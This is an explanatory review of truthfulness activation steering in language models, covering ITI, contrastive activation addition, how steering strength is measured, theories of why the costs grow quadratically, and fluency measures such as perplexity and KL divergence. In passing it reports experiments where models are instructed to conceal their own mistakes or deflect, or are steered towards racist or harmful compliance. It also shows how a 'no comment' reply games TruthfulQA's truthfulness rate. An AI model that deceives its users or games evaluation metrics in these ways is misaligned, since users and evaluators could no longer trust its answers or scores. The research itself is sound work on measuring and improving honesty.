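# What stronger truthfulness steering costs in fluency, knowledge and helpfulness

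## What truthfulness steering is and what "strength" measures

Truthfulness steering aims to make a language model's answers more truthful while the model runs, without retraining it. Researchers look for a direction in the model's internal activations that separates true statements from false ones. They then add a vector along that direction, called the steering vector, each time the model produces another piece of text. The steering strength, which most papers write as α, is how much of the vector they add. Raising α tends to make answers more truthful up to a point, but it can also make the text less fluent, the answers less informative, or the model worse at tasks that have little to do with truthfulness. Much of the work on this trade-off goes back to inference-time intervention (ITI), which Li, Patel and colleagues introduced in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023).

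### Where in the model the push goes

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A decoding rule picks one and appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text.

A model first turns each token into a vector of several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back. This running total is called the residual stream, and the model decodes its final value into a prediction of the next token, as *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. An activation is the vector that any of these parts produces for a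 given token. LLaMA-7B, the small open model used in most of the ITI experiments, has 32 layers with 32 heads each.

### ITI step by step

Li and colleagues found that a simple classifier could use LLaMA-7B's activations to tell true answers from false ones, with an accuracy about 40 percentage points higher than that of the model's own answers. This gap motivates ITI, because if the model already contains information about which answers are true, changing the right activations might make its answers more truthful.

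To choose which attention heads to steer, they turned the reference answers in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions about common misconceptions, into 5,918 question-answer pairs labeled true or false. They ran each pair through the model and recorded every head's activation at the last token. For each head, they trained a probe, a linear classifier that predicts the label from that head's activation alone, on four fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest. Many probes did no better than chance, while the most accurate, for a head in layer 14, reached 83.3%. ITI steers only the K heads with the most accurate probes. The usual setting for LLaMA-7B is K = 48, which is under 5% of the heads.

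For each of those heads, Li and colleagues averaged the activations on true answers and on false answers, then used the vector from the false mean to the true mean as the steering direction. Steering along the probe's own weights worked less well, even though they also separate true from false. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this gap in three newer models. At equal disturbance to unrelated text, steering along the best truthfulness probe shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as steering along the mean difference did.

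Finally, ITI measures how much each head's activations normally vary along its direction, as a standard deviation σ, and adds α of these standard deviations to the head's output at every generated token. In symbols, leaving out the feed-forward block:

$$\tilde a_{l,h} = a_{l,h} + \alpha\,\sigma_{l,h}\,\theta_{l,h}, \qquad x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h} Q_{l,h}\,\tilde a_{l,h}$$

Here $x_l$ is the residual stream entering layer $l$, and $a_{l,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in that layer, in the head's own smaller space, after mixing in information from other tokens. ITI shifts this output to $\tilde a_{l,h}$, and the matrix $Q_{l,h}$ maps the shifted output back into the residual stream. The vector $\theta_{l,h}$ is the truthful direction, scaled to length 1 for the K chosen heads and set to zero for the rest.

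Because $Q_{l,h}$ is a fixed matrix, the part ITI adds to the formula is a separate term, $\alpha\sum_h \sigma_{l,h}\,Q_{l,h}\,\theta_{l,h}$. This term doesn't depend on the question, the token or the answer so far, so ITI adds one constant vector per layer. Li and colleagues point out that this vector can be written into the layer's bias term, a constant that many networks add anyway, so steering adds almost no computation. This is uniform steering, in which every token gets the same push, including punctuation and tokens that were already leading to a correct answer.

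Even here, α does not specify which tokens are steered. A bias written into the weights also acts on the prompt tokens, whereas IBM's *Inference-Time Intervention (ITI)*, a software walkthrough with K = 48 and α = 15, steers only the tokens after the prompt. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) call the full specification of layer, coefficient and token positions the "operating point".

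### Adding one vector to the residual stream

Other methods change the residual stream directly instead of individual heads. The simplest takes a pair of prompts, such as one about love and one about hate, subtracts the second prompt's activations from the first's at some layer, and adds the difference back during generation. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) makes this more robust by averaging the difference over many pairs. Each pair is the same multiple-choice question with two different answer letters, one showing the behaviour to be controlled and one showing its opposite. The method multiplies the averaged difference by a small number such as 1 or 2, or by a negative number to suppress the behaviour, and adds the result at a single layer to every token after the prompt.

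ITI also changes the residual stream, so it is more similar to contrastive activation addition than it first appears. But ITI acts at several layers and only within the subspaces that the chosen heads write to, while contrastive activation addition acts at one layer and can add a vector in any direction.

### Why strengths from different papers do not compare

ITI on LLaMA-7B uses α = 15, and contrastive activation addition typically uses 1 or 2. These values are in different units, so ITI does not necessarily push ten times as hard. Herbster and colleagues use α for three different quantities in one paper. Sadeghi and Becker measure strength in yet another unit, the length (norm) of the activation they steer.

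| Method | Where the push enters | What a strength of 1 means |
|---|---|---|
| ITI (Li and colleagues) | Chosen attention heads, several layers | One standard deviation of that head's activations along its direction |
| Contrastive activation addition (Panickssery and colleagues) | Residual stream, one layer | One mean difference, rescaled to a length common to all behaviours |
| Uniform steering (Herbster and colleagues) | Residual stream, one layer | The full gap between the honest and dishonest averages |
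| Steering to a target (Herbster and colleagues) | Same, but only tokens on the dishonest side | Landing one standard deviation beyond the honest average |
| Steering by reflection (Herbster and colleagues) | Same, but only tokens on the dishonest side | Full reflection across the boundary between the two classes |
| Norm-relative steering (Sadeghi and Becker) | Residual stream, one layer | A push as long as the activation itself |

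The two methods' strength scales have different zero points. Setting α = 0 leaves the model unchanged under uniform steering, but under steering to a target it still moves every token on the dishonest side to the honest average.

Strengths measured in multiples of a mean difference can also be hard to compare between papers, because some mean differences are longer than others. *Genesis Steering* (2026) compares several vectors that flip a model between refusing and complying with a request. On the open model Tülu-3-8B, the vectors needed roughly the same absolute strength. But in multiples of each raw mean difference, the median strength on one set of prompts ranged from 0.82 to 2.46, because the longest vector was about twice the length of the shortest. Without normalisation, the longer vectors would have looked more efficient for reasons unrelated to their direction.

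The strength of a given coefficient also depends on the model. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) applied the same raw coefficient across the Qwen3 family and found that the push ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation's length, with no clean relation to model size. In these raw units, steering seemed to grow more effective as models got bigger. That trend disappeared when they corrected the units, and also when they instead corrected either of two other measurement choices.

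The natural fix is to state strength as a share of the activation's length, as Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) do for each token in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. This helps, but it does not make strengths comparable across all models. Sadeghi and Becker used a share of 0.1 as their reference strength in a LLaMA and a Qwen model but had to use 0.01 in Gemma, whose activations are far longer at the layer they steered. How much a push disturbs a model also depends on its direction. Li and colleagues pushed LLaMA-7B's heads 20 standard deviations along random directions, further than the usual ITI setting, and the model's behaviour barely changed.

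Some methods have no additive coefficient. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) compares additive steering, with coefficients from −10 to 10, with methods whose strength is an angle of rotation. One way to compare such methods is to match them on a result. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) searches for the fixed strength at which activations align with the steering direction, on average, as closely as under a per-token method. Sadeghi and Becker instead match on side effects, comparing the directions' benefits at the same amount of change on neutral sentences. Raising α and observing the effects is informative within one method and one model. For comparing different methods, a trade-off curve is more useful because it plots the gain in truthfulness against a side effect, such as lost fluency, as the strength varies,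 and so does not depend on α's units.

### How TruthfulQA scores an answer

The gain in such curves is usually a score on *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). This benchmark has two tracks, and its questions are designed to elicit falsehoods that people often repeat, such as the belief that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

In the multiple-choice track, the evaluator computes the probability the model assigns to each of several ready-made answers. *No One Size Fits All* (2026) gives the two standard scores. MC1 is the share of questions on which the single true option gets the highest probability, and MC2 is the share of probability that falls on the true answers when there are several. Both scores take little compute and need no judge, but neither can detect whether the model has begun to ramble or dodge questions, because the model writes no text in this track.

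In the generation track the model writes its own answer, and a human or a fine-tuned judge model marks it twice. The truthfulness rate is the share of answers that avoid asserting a falsehood. The informativeness rate is the share that give the asker relevant information. Lin and colleagues deliberately count a non-answer as truthful, which makes the first rate easy to game. Take a model that replies "I have no comment" to everything. Its truthfulness rate is 100%. On any question that has an answer, its informativeness mark is 0.1 out of 1, well below the 0.5 an answer needs to count as informative. (On an unanswerable question the same reply gets full marks, as it should.)

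For this reason the main metric in the ITI paper is the true\*informative score, the product of truthfulness and informativeness. It penalizes a model that always declines to answer, but works much less well for one that sometimes declines, as the original GPT-3 results show. With its default prompt, the largest GPT-3 was truthful on 20.4% of questions and informative on 97.6%. A prompt that told it to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain raised truthfulness to 58.1% and cut informativeness to 63.3%. The product nearly doubled, from about 20% to 37%, but the share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%. Multiplying the two rates ignores whether the same answers are both true and informative, and when truthfulness comes from declining to answer, they mostly are not. Xenos and colleagues also compute the score by multiplying the two percentages.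 The ITI experiments put nearly the same "no comment" instruction before every question, so the steered model can always decline to answer.

### What can get worse

Stronger steering can make a model's answers less informative while its English stays flawless, so fluency needs its own measure. Researchers mostly use cross-entropy, the model's average loss when predicting text, or perplexity, which is e raised to that loss when the loss is in nats. They apply these measures in two different ways. Li and colleagues run the steered model on ordinary web text to measure how much worse it has become at predicting text. Herbster and colleagues run the unsteered model on the steered model's answers to measure how unnatural the steered model's writing has become.

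Divergence is broader than either. The KL divergence compares the next-token probabilities of the unsteered model, $p_0$, with those of the steered one, $p_\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_\alpha)=\sum_v p_0(v)\,\log\frac{p_0(v)}{p_\alpha(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and the result is zero only if steering leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Some divergence is intended on a question the model used to get wrong. On unrelated neutral text, divergence is a side effect, but it shows only that the predictions changed, not that they got worse.

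Researchers measure general knowledge separately, usually with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects. Like TruthfulQA's multiple-choice track, MMLU can miss problems that appear only when the model writes its own answers.

Changes in answer length can distort the measurement of the other costs, even though length looks like the least of them. A shorter answer makes fewer claims, so it has fewer chances to be false. Lin and colleagues also found that their automatic judges did poorly on long, multi-sentence answers, sometimes marking true ones false, and were strongly biased towards rating longer answers as informative. Steering that only changes the length of a model's answers can therefore change both TruthfulQA rates.

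## Why a stronger push costs more: the theory

Two theoretical papers derive that the benefit of steering at first grows roughly in proportion to its strength and then levels off, while the harm starts near zero and grows with the square of the strength. Doubling the strength of weak steering therefore roughly doubles the benefit but quadruples the harm, so steering should be worthwhile at low strengths but not past some point.

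Measurements suggest similar shapes. In *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024) steered Llama 2 and Mistral models towards several concepts. They fitted a tanh curve (an S-shape that flattens at both ends) to the effect, and a parabola to the logarithm of perplexity, which is the cross-entropy. They chose both curves from the shape of the data, not from a theory. Truthfulness was one of the easier concepts to steer. In one Mistral-7B setup, the probability of a truthful answer ranged from 0.22 to 0.78 across strengths that kept perplexity below 10.

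### A lower bound on the gain

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) proposed the earlier of the two theories in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*. They score behaviour from −1 to 1, as the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one. For truthfulness, a score of −0.5 would mean 25% true answers and 75% false ones.

To keep the mathematics simple, the theory treats each answer as a single token. A model gives every token a score, called a logit, by taking the dot product of the final activation and that token's vector. It then exponentiates the logits and rescales them into probabilities. Steering changes the final activation, so it raises some logits and lowers others.

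The bound on the gain needs two premises:

- **Proportionality.** The change in the final activation has length λα, so it grows in proportion to the strength α.
- **Linear separability.** The change favours every aligned answer over every misaligned one. Per unit of its length, it widens the gap between their logits by at least a margin Δ.

Under these premises, steering multiplies the odds of an aligned answer by at least $e^{\Delta\lambda\alpha}$. Converting odds back to the scale from −1 to 1 gives a tanh. With $B_0$ as the unsteered behaviour, the theorem reads:

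$$B(\alpha) \;\ge\; \tanh\!\big(\Delta\lambda\,\alpha + \operatorname{artanh} B_0\big)$$

The proof correctly ends with Δλ/2 instead of Δλ, because converting from odds requires the factor of one half. This leaves the shape of the curve unchanged but doubles the strength needed to reach the same guaranteed behaviour.

A tanh is nearly straight in the middle, so behaviour at first improves roughly linearly with the strength of the push. But a model that starts very close to −1 is on the flat lower end of the curve, where a weak push barely changes its behaviour.

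### An upper bound on correct answers

Wolf and colleagues analyse the harm from steering on questions unrelated to the steered behaviour, such as a genetics question for a model steered against racism. They assume that the push affects the likely answers at random, without favouring the correct one.

Random changes to the logits do harm because each answer's weight is the exponential of its logit. Suppose a question has two wrong answers, each with weight 1, and the push raises one logit by 1 and lowers the other by 1, relative to the correct answer. The weights become 2.72 and 0.37, so their total rises from 2 to 3.09 and the correct answer loses probability. Shifts half as large raise the total only to 2.26, about a quarter of the increase, because the harm grows quadratically with the size of the shifts.

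If $P_0$ is the probability of the correct answer without steering, the bound is:

$$P(\alpha) \;\le\; \frac{P_0}{P_0 + (1-P_0)\,k\,(1-\varepsilon)\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\lambda\sigma\beta)^2\alpha^2\right)}$$

The product λσβ measures how strongly the push disturbs the answers. σ is the spread of the random effects per unit of length, and β is an averaging factor of about 0.8. ε is the probability of the unlikely tokens that the analysis ignores. The factor k, which Wolf and colleagues write as α, measures how tight the bound is, and 1 is the tightest. The bound falls as a parabola near zero strength and approaches zero at large strengths.

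The bound holds for a given question with probability 1 − 2/T, where T is the number of likely tokens, so with ten tokens the probability is 80%. The bound can fail when every wrong answer moves in the same direction relative to the correct one. If they all move down, the random push improves the answer.

### A worked example

The table uses invented but plausible values: $B_0$ = −0.5, Δλ = 0.5, $P_0$ = 0.9, λσβ = 0.5, k = 1 and ε = 0.

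| Strength α | Behaviour at least (theorem as stated) | Behaviour at least (with the factor ½) | Correct answers at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.90 |
| 1 | −0.05 | −0.29 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.42 | −0.05 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.75 |

In the theorem as stated, the first unit of strength increases the target behaviour by 0.45 and lowers the share of correct answers by about one percentage point. Raising the strength from 2 to 4 adds a similar 0.47 but lowers the share of correct answers by eleven points.

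Setting k = 1 is an idealisation, because the proof only gives values up to 0.5. At k = 0.5, the bound starts at 0.95, above the true value of 0.90, and drops below 0.90 only when the strength exceeds 2.8. Until then, the theorem does not rule out that steering makes the model more accurate.

The theorem also doesn't establish Wolf and colleagues' conclusion that weak steering does little harm, because an upper bound that falls slowly is compatible with a true accuracy that falls fast. Their randomness premise supports the conclusion better. On any single question, a weak push changes the probability of the correct answer linearly, up or down depending on which answers it favours. If the premise holds, these linear changes cancel over many questions and only the quadratic part remains. Weak steering therefore does little harm only if the linear changes do cancel.

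As steering strength grows, random effects move average accuracy on questions with N options towards 1/N. This lowers accuracy on questions the model usually got right and raises it on questions where the model was confidently wrong.

### How well the premises hold

Wolf and colleagues tested their assumptions on Llama 2 13B and its chat version. As they had assumed, the change in the logits was proportional to the steering strength when the strength was small, with a slope (λ) of 40 to 60.

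To estimate the random effects, they measured how far steering moved each token's logit relative to the correct answer's. They did this for the ten most likely tokens on knowledge questions, which together held more than 90% of the probability. The changes roughly followed a bell curve whose width grew in proportion to steering strength, by about 0.5 per unit in the chat model and 0.1 to 0.2 in the base model. This puts λσβ between about 0.1 and 0.4. Fitting the theorem's curve to measured accuracy gave higher values, 0.33 to 0.66, but of the same order of magnitude.

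Separability has weaker support. The direct measurements of Δλ gave values of 0.1 to 0.4, but fitting the tanh to measured behaviour required 0.5 to 3. Restoring the missing factor of one half doubles the fitted values, which widens the gap. Wolf and colleagues say the values differ because the direct estimate covers the whole range of steering strengths, while behaviour changes mostly within a narrow part of it.

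The direct test was also lenient in two ways. It measured the distance between the average aligned token and the average misaligned token, but the theorem requires a gap between every pair. It also drew its "good" and "bad" tokens from the most likely tokens with and without steering, so some separation along the steering direction was inevitable.

A weaker version of the theorem allows a few misaligned answers on the wrong side of the divide. It guarantees slightly less, and only up to a limited strength, because a strong enough push also amplifies the misplaced answers. This version suits truthfulness better, since even ITI's best probe misclassified about one answer in six. In its favour, truthfulness was the only concept von Rütte and colleagues tested for which more accurate detection clearly went with more effective steering.

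The assumption of randomness is harder to defend for truthfulness. The directions in these tests concerned racism and harmful requests, which have little to do with international law or genetics. A truthfulness direction is derived from the difference between true and false answers, so it may well favour the correct option on a factual question. ITI raised LLaMA-7B's score on MMLU.

### Behaviour, exam questions and code

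In their main experiments, Wolf and colleagues steered the base model away from racism and harmful compliance, and the chat model towards them. They built each vector from 128 pairs of contrasting prompts and measured behaviour on 100 racist statements or 100 harmful instructions. Every curve had roughly the predicted S-shape, and a strength of 2.5 was always enough to move behaviour from negative to positive.

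The S-shape is weaker evidence than it looks. For harmful instructions, the model always produced its most likely token, so its behaviour on each instruction switched abruptly at some strength. The smooth curve came from averaging over instructions that switched at different strengths, and many theories would predict that.

To measure the loss in performance, they applied the same vectors while the models answered MMLU questions in international law, medical genetics and high-school computer science, 100 per subject. The probability of the correct option peaked near zero strength, fell slowly at first and then dropped towards 25%, the level of guessing among four options. At a strength of 2.5 the loss was still modest. Llama 3.1 8B models gave similar results.

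They also tested the chat model on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Performance again peaked when steering strength was near zero and fell roughly as a parabola in both directions, though not equally.

The theory gives a weaker guarantee for code, because a program is many tokens long. Wolf and colleagues extend the bound to an answer of N tokens by multiplying the bounds for each token, but the result holds only with probability 1 − 2N/T. With ten likely tokens at each step (T = 10), this guarantees nothing for answers of five tokens or more. They also offer a looser alternative, which applies the one-token bound to a single token of the answer.

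### How single tokens rise and fall

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) replaces the bounds with exact formulas, but for a much simpler model. The model's vocabulary is divided into separate concepts, such as lowercase and uppercase letters, and each context contains tokens from only one concept. The model learns one vector per context and a matrix that turns the vector into logits. After training, it matches the probabilities in its training data exactly. The steering vector is again a mean difference, here between contexts with and without the target concept.

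In this model, steering reweights each token by a simple factor:

$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p_0(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p_0(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

$M(z)$ measures how much more likely token $z$ is after the contexts that show the concept than after the other contexts, as an average difference in log probability. It is positive for tokens of the target concept and zero or negative for the rest.

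A token's probability rises as long as its $M$ is above the current average over all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. But steering keeps moving probability towards tokens with high $M$, so this average keeps rising. Most tokens eventually fall below it and start to decline. An invented vocabulary of three tokens shows the pattern:

| Strength α | Token with M = 2 | Token with M = 1 | Token with M = −1 | Average M |
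|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | −0.55 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 1.64 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.05 | under 0.001 | 1.95 |

The middle token belongs to the target concept, but its probability peaks and then falls once the average passes 1. Only the tokens with the highest $M$ keep becoming more likely. Tokens outside the concept peak earlier than those inside it, so at some strengths the concept is already common and the model still uses varied words. Above those strengths, the output collapses onto a few tokens.

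Summing over all the target tokens gives a steadily rising, S-shaped curve, consistent with the curves that von Rütte and colleagues fitted. This part of the theory does not transfer easily to truthfulness, because it treats a concept as a set of words. True and false answers mostly use the same words, and "yes" can be true for one question and false for another.

### Why the cost has no linear term

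The result about cost does not need concepts to be sets of words. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that for weak steering, cross-entropy on the training data rises by:

$$\Delta \mathrm{CE}(\alpha) \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\sum_j \pi_j\,\mathrm{Var}_j(M)$$

Here $\pi_j$ is how often context $j$ occurs, and $\mathrm{Var}_j(M)$ is the variance of $M$ over the tokens that may follow it. A vector that affects all likely next tokens alike raises the cross-entropy only a little, while one that strongly boosts some of them over others raises it more. In the three-token example, the cross-entropy rises by 0.0045 at a strength of 0.1 and by 0.0187 at 0.2, about four times as much.

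The linear term is zero because training minimizes cross-entropy, and at a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, including the steering direction. The slope at zero strength is the average $M$ under the model's predictions minus the average $M$ in the data. A perfectly trained model's predictions match the data, so this difference is zero. That leaves the quadratic term, which is proportional to a variance and so cannot be negative. A small push in either direction therefore raises the loss or at best leaves it unchanged.

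For such a model, the rise in cross-entropy also equals the KL divergence between the unsteered and steered predictions. KL divergence from the unsteered model is smallest at zero strength, however well the model was trained, so it never has a linear term in steering strength, although a loss measured against real text or a benchmark can have one.

The cost is quadratic in Wolf and colleagues' model because random gains and losses cancel across questions, and in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' model because training has already made every available linear improvement.

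### Why a small push can still raise a score

Neither reason applies to a benchmark that rewards something different from what training did. TruthfulQA is a clear example, because a model that predicts human text well will also repeat popular misconceptions.

Suppose that 60% of texts on some topic state a misconception and 40% state the truth, and that the model predicts exactly these proportions. A push then raises the log-odds of the true answer by α. On ordinary text the model was already optimal, so its loss can only rise. On the benchmark, where only the true answer counts, the loss falls at once:

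| Strength α | Rise in loss on ordinary text | Fall in loss on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0012 | 0.059 |
| 0.2 | 0.0049 | 0.115 |

Doubling the push quadruples the damage and nearly doubles the gain. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write that steering "necessarily degrades global performance", which is true of the loss that training minimised, but individual test scores need not fall. A model's MMLU score, for example, is not at its maximum, so a weak push can raise or lower it.

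If a side effect is linear, reversing the push should turn a gain into a loss, whereas a purely quadratic loss is the same in both directions. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found the linear pattern in two Gemma 2 models. Some weak pushes improved scores unrelated to the target, and reversing the direction removed or reversed the improvement. They take this as evidence that the model's concepts are entangled, so that steering one also moves others. At higher strengths, side effects generally grew along with the intended effect, as both theories predict.

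### When the output no longer depends on the prompt

The parabola cannot continue forever, because real transformers rescale the final activation to a standard size before computing logits. With a very strong push, the steering vector is much larger than everything else in the activation, and after rescaling only its direction is left. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the logits then approach fixed values that do not depend on the prompt, so cross-entropy levels off.

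At that point, the model mostly produces words associated with the vector. At a strength of 200, vectors for joy made words such as "happiness" and "laughter" likely, while vectors for lying made "absurd" and "thieves" likely, but also "truth". An extreme push can therefore bring up the topic of honesty without changing how honest the model is.

This limits the earlier theorem on behaviour. Wolf and colleagues conclude that a large enough push can guarantee almost perfectly aligned answers, but the guarantee assumes that the final change keeps growing with strength. Rescaling stops that growth, and they observed that the change was proportional to strength only at small strengths. The plateau does fit their MMLU results. A model that picks the same letter for every question scores about 25% when the correct answers are spread evenly over four options.

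### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B, including GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral models. They steered towards twelve concepts, among them evil, joy, lying and medicine. For each vector, they compared 500 texts that showed the concept with 500 that did not.

The predictions about cross-entropy matched the results best. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy in all the models was lowest near zero strength, rose as steering got stronger in either direction, and leveled off at large strengths. The probabilities of individual tokens also rose and fell as predicted, although steering early layers often made words unrelated to the concept more likely.

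The S-shaped rise of the target concept was less reliable. For each strength, the researchers sampled 32 completions of 12 prompts and had another model judge whether the concept was present. The curves matched the prediction more often than not, but they were messier for harder concepts such as lying, and less consistent for Llama 2 than for other models. The judge caused some of the mismatches. For example, steering Gemma 3 1B towards evil produced an early bump because the judge counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, and a stricter judging prompt removed most of it. The usual judging prompt accepted any related word, even in a nonsensical sentence, so these curves measure vocabulary more than behaviour.

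MMLU scores also fell as steering towards evil got stronger, following the same pattern as the worsening in cross-entropy. The cost therefore extends beyond next-token prediction, but this test covered only one direction, which is unrelated to factual accuracy. None of the twelve vectors was a truthfulness vector of the kind ITI uses.

### Where the damage arises inside the model

Neither theory covers what the push does in the layers between where it is added and the final logits. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) looks for the damage there. It studies steering of attention queries, the vectors that determine which earlier tokens a head reads from, and traces the loss of general ability to attention moving to the wrong tokens. If this is the main cause, protecting the attention pattern should allow stronger steering with the same loss of ability, which the logit theories don't predict.

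*Why Steering Works* (2026) instead assumes that ordinary activations lie near a curved surface, and that later layers work worse the further a push moves an activation away from it. This would naturally explain breakdown at high strengths, but the paper assumes the decline rather than deriving it. Steering would do some harm even without such a surface. The simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues has no attention or later layers, yet the harm still grows quadratically with steering strength, because steering changes probabilities that were already right.

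A stronger push has worse side effects in some directions than in others. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) measures the curvature of a behavioural loss as the steering vector changes, in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. A few sharply curved directions caused a disproportionate share of the divergence from the unsteered model. Steering along them also reversed the intended behaviour in all 36 conditions, on 53–100% of inputs. Part of a steering vector can therefore add side effects while working against the intended behaviour, and removing that part might improve the trade-off at any strength.

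The theories thus predict the shape of the curves but not the steering strength at which the loss of ability becomes unacceptable. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), the usable range of strengths varied with the behaviour, the direction, the layer, the model and how much lost ability the user would tolerate.

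## Divergence from the unsteered model and loss of fluency

Researchers measure the effect of steering on fluency in four main ways. The measures differ in the source of the text and which model scores it, so a steered model can do well on one and badly on another.

| Measurement | Text | Model that scores it | What it mainly misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on human text | Web pages or other human writing | The steered model | Errors that build up once the model continues its own output |
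| KL divergence | Usually human writing | The steered and unsteered models, compared at each token | Whether the changes make the predictions better or worse |
| Loss on steered text | The steered model's answers | An unsteered model | Repetition, which is easy to predict |
| Coherence score | The steered model's answers | A judge model | Falsehoods in fluent prose |

Papers often report either loss as perplexity, so the word alone doesn't tell the reader which of the two a paper measured.

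### Loss and divergence on human text

Li and colleagues used the loss on human text and the KL divergence to help choose a strength for ITI. They computed both on a sample of Open Web Text, a public collection of web pages. At each position, the steered model reads the human author's words so far and predicts the next token, so it never continues from its own mistakes.

Small increases in loss and KL divergence can therefore accompany serious problems in the generated text. Suppose steering moves 1% of the probability at every step to a nonsense token and shrinks all other probabilities in proportion. The loss on human text and the KL divergence each rise by only about 0.01 nats. But if the model samples 300 tokens from these predictions, it has a 95% chance of producing the nonsense token at least once, and every later token is conditioned on it. If the model always picks the most likely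 token instead, the nonsense may never appear, so the same loss and KL divergence can accompany very different text depending on the decoding rule.

Loss on human text also mixes accuracy with confidence. It rises if steering makes the model less sure of the right word, even when that word is still its first choice. Loss can also be low when the model predicts incorrectly. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a class of transformer models, if a model predicts one sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence that it predicts incorrectly with very low perplexity.

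KL divergence needs no right answer, so it measures only how much the predictions changed.

### Why repetitive text can have low perplexity

Measuring the loss on steered text avoids the first problem, because it uses what the model actually writes. The scoring model must be unsteered. If the steered model scored its own answers, the steering that made an odd phrase likely would also give that phrase a low loss.

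*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) steers a model towards particular values on 50 questions, then removes the steering and computes the perplexity of the responses alone. Mean perplexity rose from 2.27 without steering to 2.48 with it, while a separate fluency score fell from 4.16 to 3.98. A second steering variant had a higher perplexity of 2.60 but a fluency score of 4.00, so its text was no less fluent than the first variant's.

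The larger flaw is that repetition makes text worse but improves its perplexity, because a phrase that has already appeared several times is easy to predict. A phrase of five tokens, each with a probability of 0.05, has a perplexity of 20. If the steered model repeats the phrase three more times, and the scoring model gives each repeated token a probability of 0.95, the perplexity of the whole text falls to 2.2.

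*Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) describes a way to study the effect of repetition directly, by feeding a model the same sentence 100 times and recording the average token probability at each repetition. In *Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022), perplexity fell as the researchers added meaningless repetition to ordinary text. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) reports the same problem with text from models whose activations the researchers had changed. Its perplexity results did not match its coherence results, so the paper treats the perplexity results as uninformative.

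*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) tested ITI, contrastive activation addition, a third steering method, prompting and fine-tuning as ways to make models write about concepts such as carrots. A judge model rated the fluency of the text, and the researchers computed its perplexity with another model. Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and fluency was zero. A text that repeated "carrots are carrot" had a perplexity of 4.29, while the well-formed question "What is the sound of the carrot?" had 50.31.

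The correlation is zero partly because the 48 combinations include fine-tuned models, whose ornate but fluent prose had high perplexity. As a single steering method gets stronger, perplexity could still rise with the damage until the model starts to repeat itself. A fall in perplexity at high strength may therefore be a sign of repetition, which can be checked by reading the text.

A much simpler measure, the number of different words divided by the total number of words (the type-token ratio), did better, with a correlation of 0.81 with judged fluency. Part of this agreement comes from the judge's instructions, which listed repetition as an example of poor fluency. The ratio also ignores word order, so a random list of different words would get a perfect score. Macocco and colleagues doubt it would detect the subtler damage that better steering methods might cause.

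### What the unsteered model expects to read

An unsteered model's loss on a steered model's answers depends on their content as well as their fluency. Herbster and colleagues instructed a model to conceal its own mistakes, then steered it towards honesty. They scored its answers using the unsteered model with honest instructions instead. A fluent lie can have a high loss under this test because an honest model would be unlikely to write it.

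For the two methods that steer only tokens on the dishonest side, cross-entropy was lowest near the best operating point, not at the weakest setting. Steering made the answers more like those of the honest model, which could outweigh any loss of fluency and so lower cross-entropy. Under uniform steering towards honesty, cross-entropy rose at higher strengths. Because cross-entropy reflects both similarity to the honest model and fluency, a low value doesn't show that steering left the model's writing unharmed.

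Herbster and colleagues computed this loss on only the first 50 tokens so that answers of different lengths would be comparable. The loss therefore doesn't measure any breakdown later in the answer or repetition across the turns of a conversation.

### What a judge adds

A judge model can detect repetition and nonsense that perplexity misses. Herbster and colleagues used one judge to score honesty and another to score coherence, both from 0 to 100. The coherence score covered fluency, structure, grammar and relevance. Without steering, Llama 3.3 70B scored 24 for honesty and 94 for coherence when instructed to deflect. At the chosen operating point for uniform steering, honesty rose to 75 and coherence fell to 89.

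The unsteered model scored well on coherence even though it deflected, so a coherence score cannot stand in for truthfulness. Steering reduced coherence only modestly, partly because Herbster and colleagues only considered operating points that kept at least 90% of the coherence of the model with honest instructions.

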